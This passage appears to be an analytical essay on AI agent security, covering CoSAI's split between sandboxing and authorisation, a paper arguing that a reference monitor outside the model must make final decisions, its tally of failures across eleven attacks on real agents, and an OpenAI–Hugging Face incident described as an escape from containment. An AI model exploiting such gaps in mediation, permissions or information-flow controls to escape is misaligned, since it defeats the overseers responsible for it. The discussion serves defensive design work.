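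The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) treats sandboxing and authorisation as separate controls of equal weight. Sandboxing controls whether an agent can reach a resource, and authorisation controls what it may do there. In CoSAI's example, a gym agent's permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a principal, an operation, a resource and a condition, and ensuring that authority only narrows when one agent delegates to another.

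### Policy outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the choice between the tool call and the kernel as secondary to its main requirement, that something outside the model makes the final decision. That reference monitor can have several parts, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, as long as they jointly check every security-relevant action and the agent can't bypass them. The model can help plan or judge an action, but security must not depend on its good behaviour.

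The paper reviews eleven attacks on real agents. Its summary lists a failure to control information flow in all eleven, excessive permissions in six and a missing check in only three. The researchers chose and classified the attacks themselves, so these proportions may not be typical. Still, the counts suggest that checking more system calls would prevent only some attacks, and that the more common problem is a lack of rules about where data may go.

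*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also answers the objection that a sufficiently capable model will break out of any system built to contain it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident seems to support this objection, but the paper attributes the incident to incomplete controls and argues that it doesn't show containment must fail. According to the paper, OpenAI had not applied complete mediation, least privilege or control of information flow to the shared registry.

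This reply is reasonable, but people could say much the same after any escape, because they can nearly always find a principle that somebody failed to apply. Developers also need to know whether they can fully apply the principles in a system that does useful work. The paper concedes that this is difficult, especially when containment relies on large, general-purpose services.

It therefore favours small, single-purpose components and requires them to withstand attacks by the model itself, just as a kernel must safely handle any system call from a hostile program. This advice conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's warning about custom components. A small new program gives an attacker less code to exploit, but a widely used one has already survived many attacks. Anthropic's repair to Cowork suggests a compromise in which new code makes one simple comparison and mature software does as much of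 the rest as possible.

The reply is more persuasive on how defences improve. People can read an explicit policy, check it against a specification and tighten it without losing the restrictions it already imposes. Training a model gives no such assurance, because correcting one behaviour may change another. A more capable agent may still find a flaw in the software that enforces the policy, but developers can fix that flaw without predicting what the model will do next.
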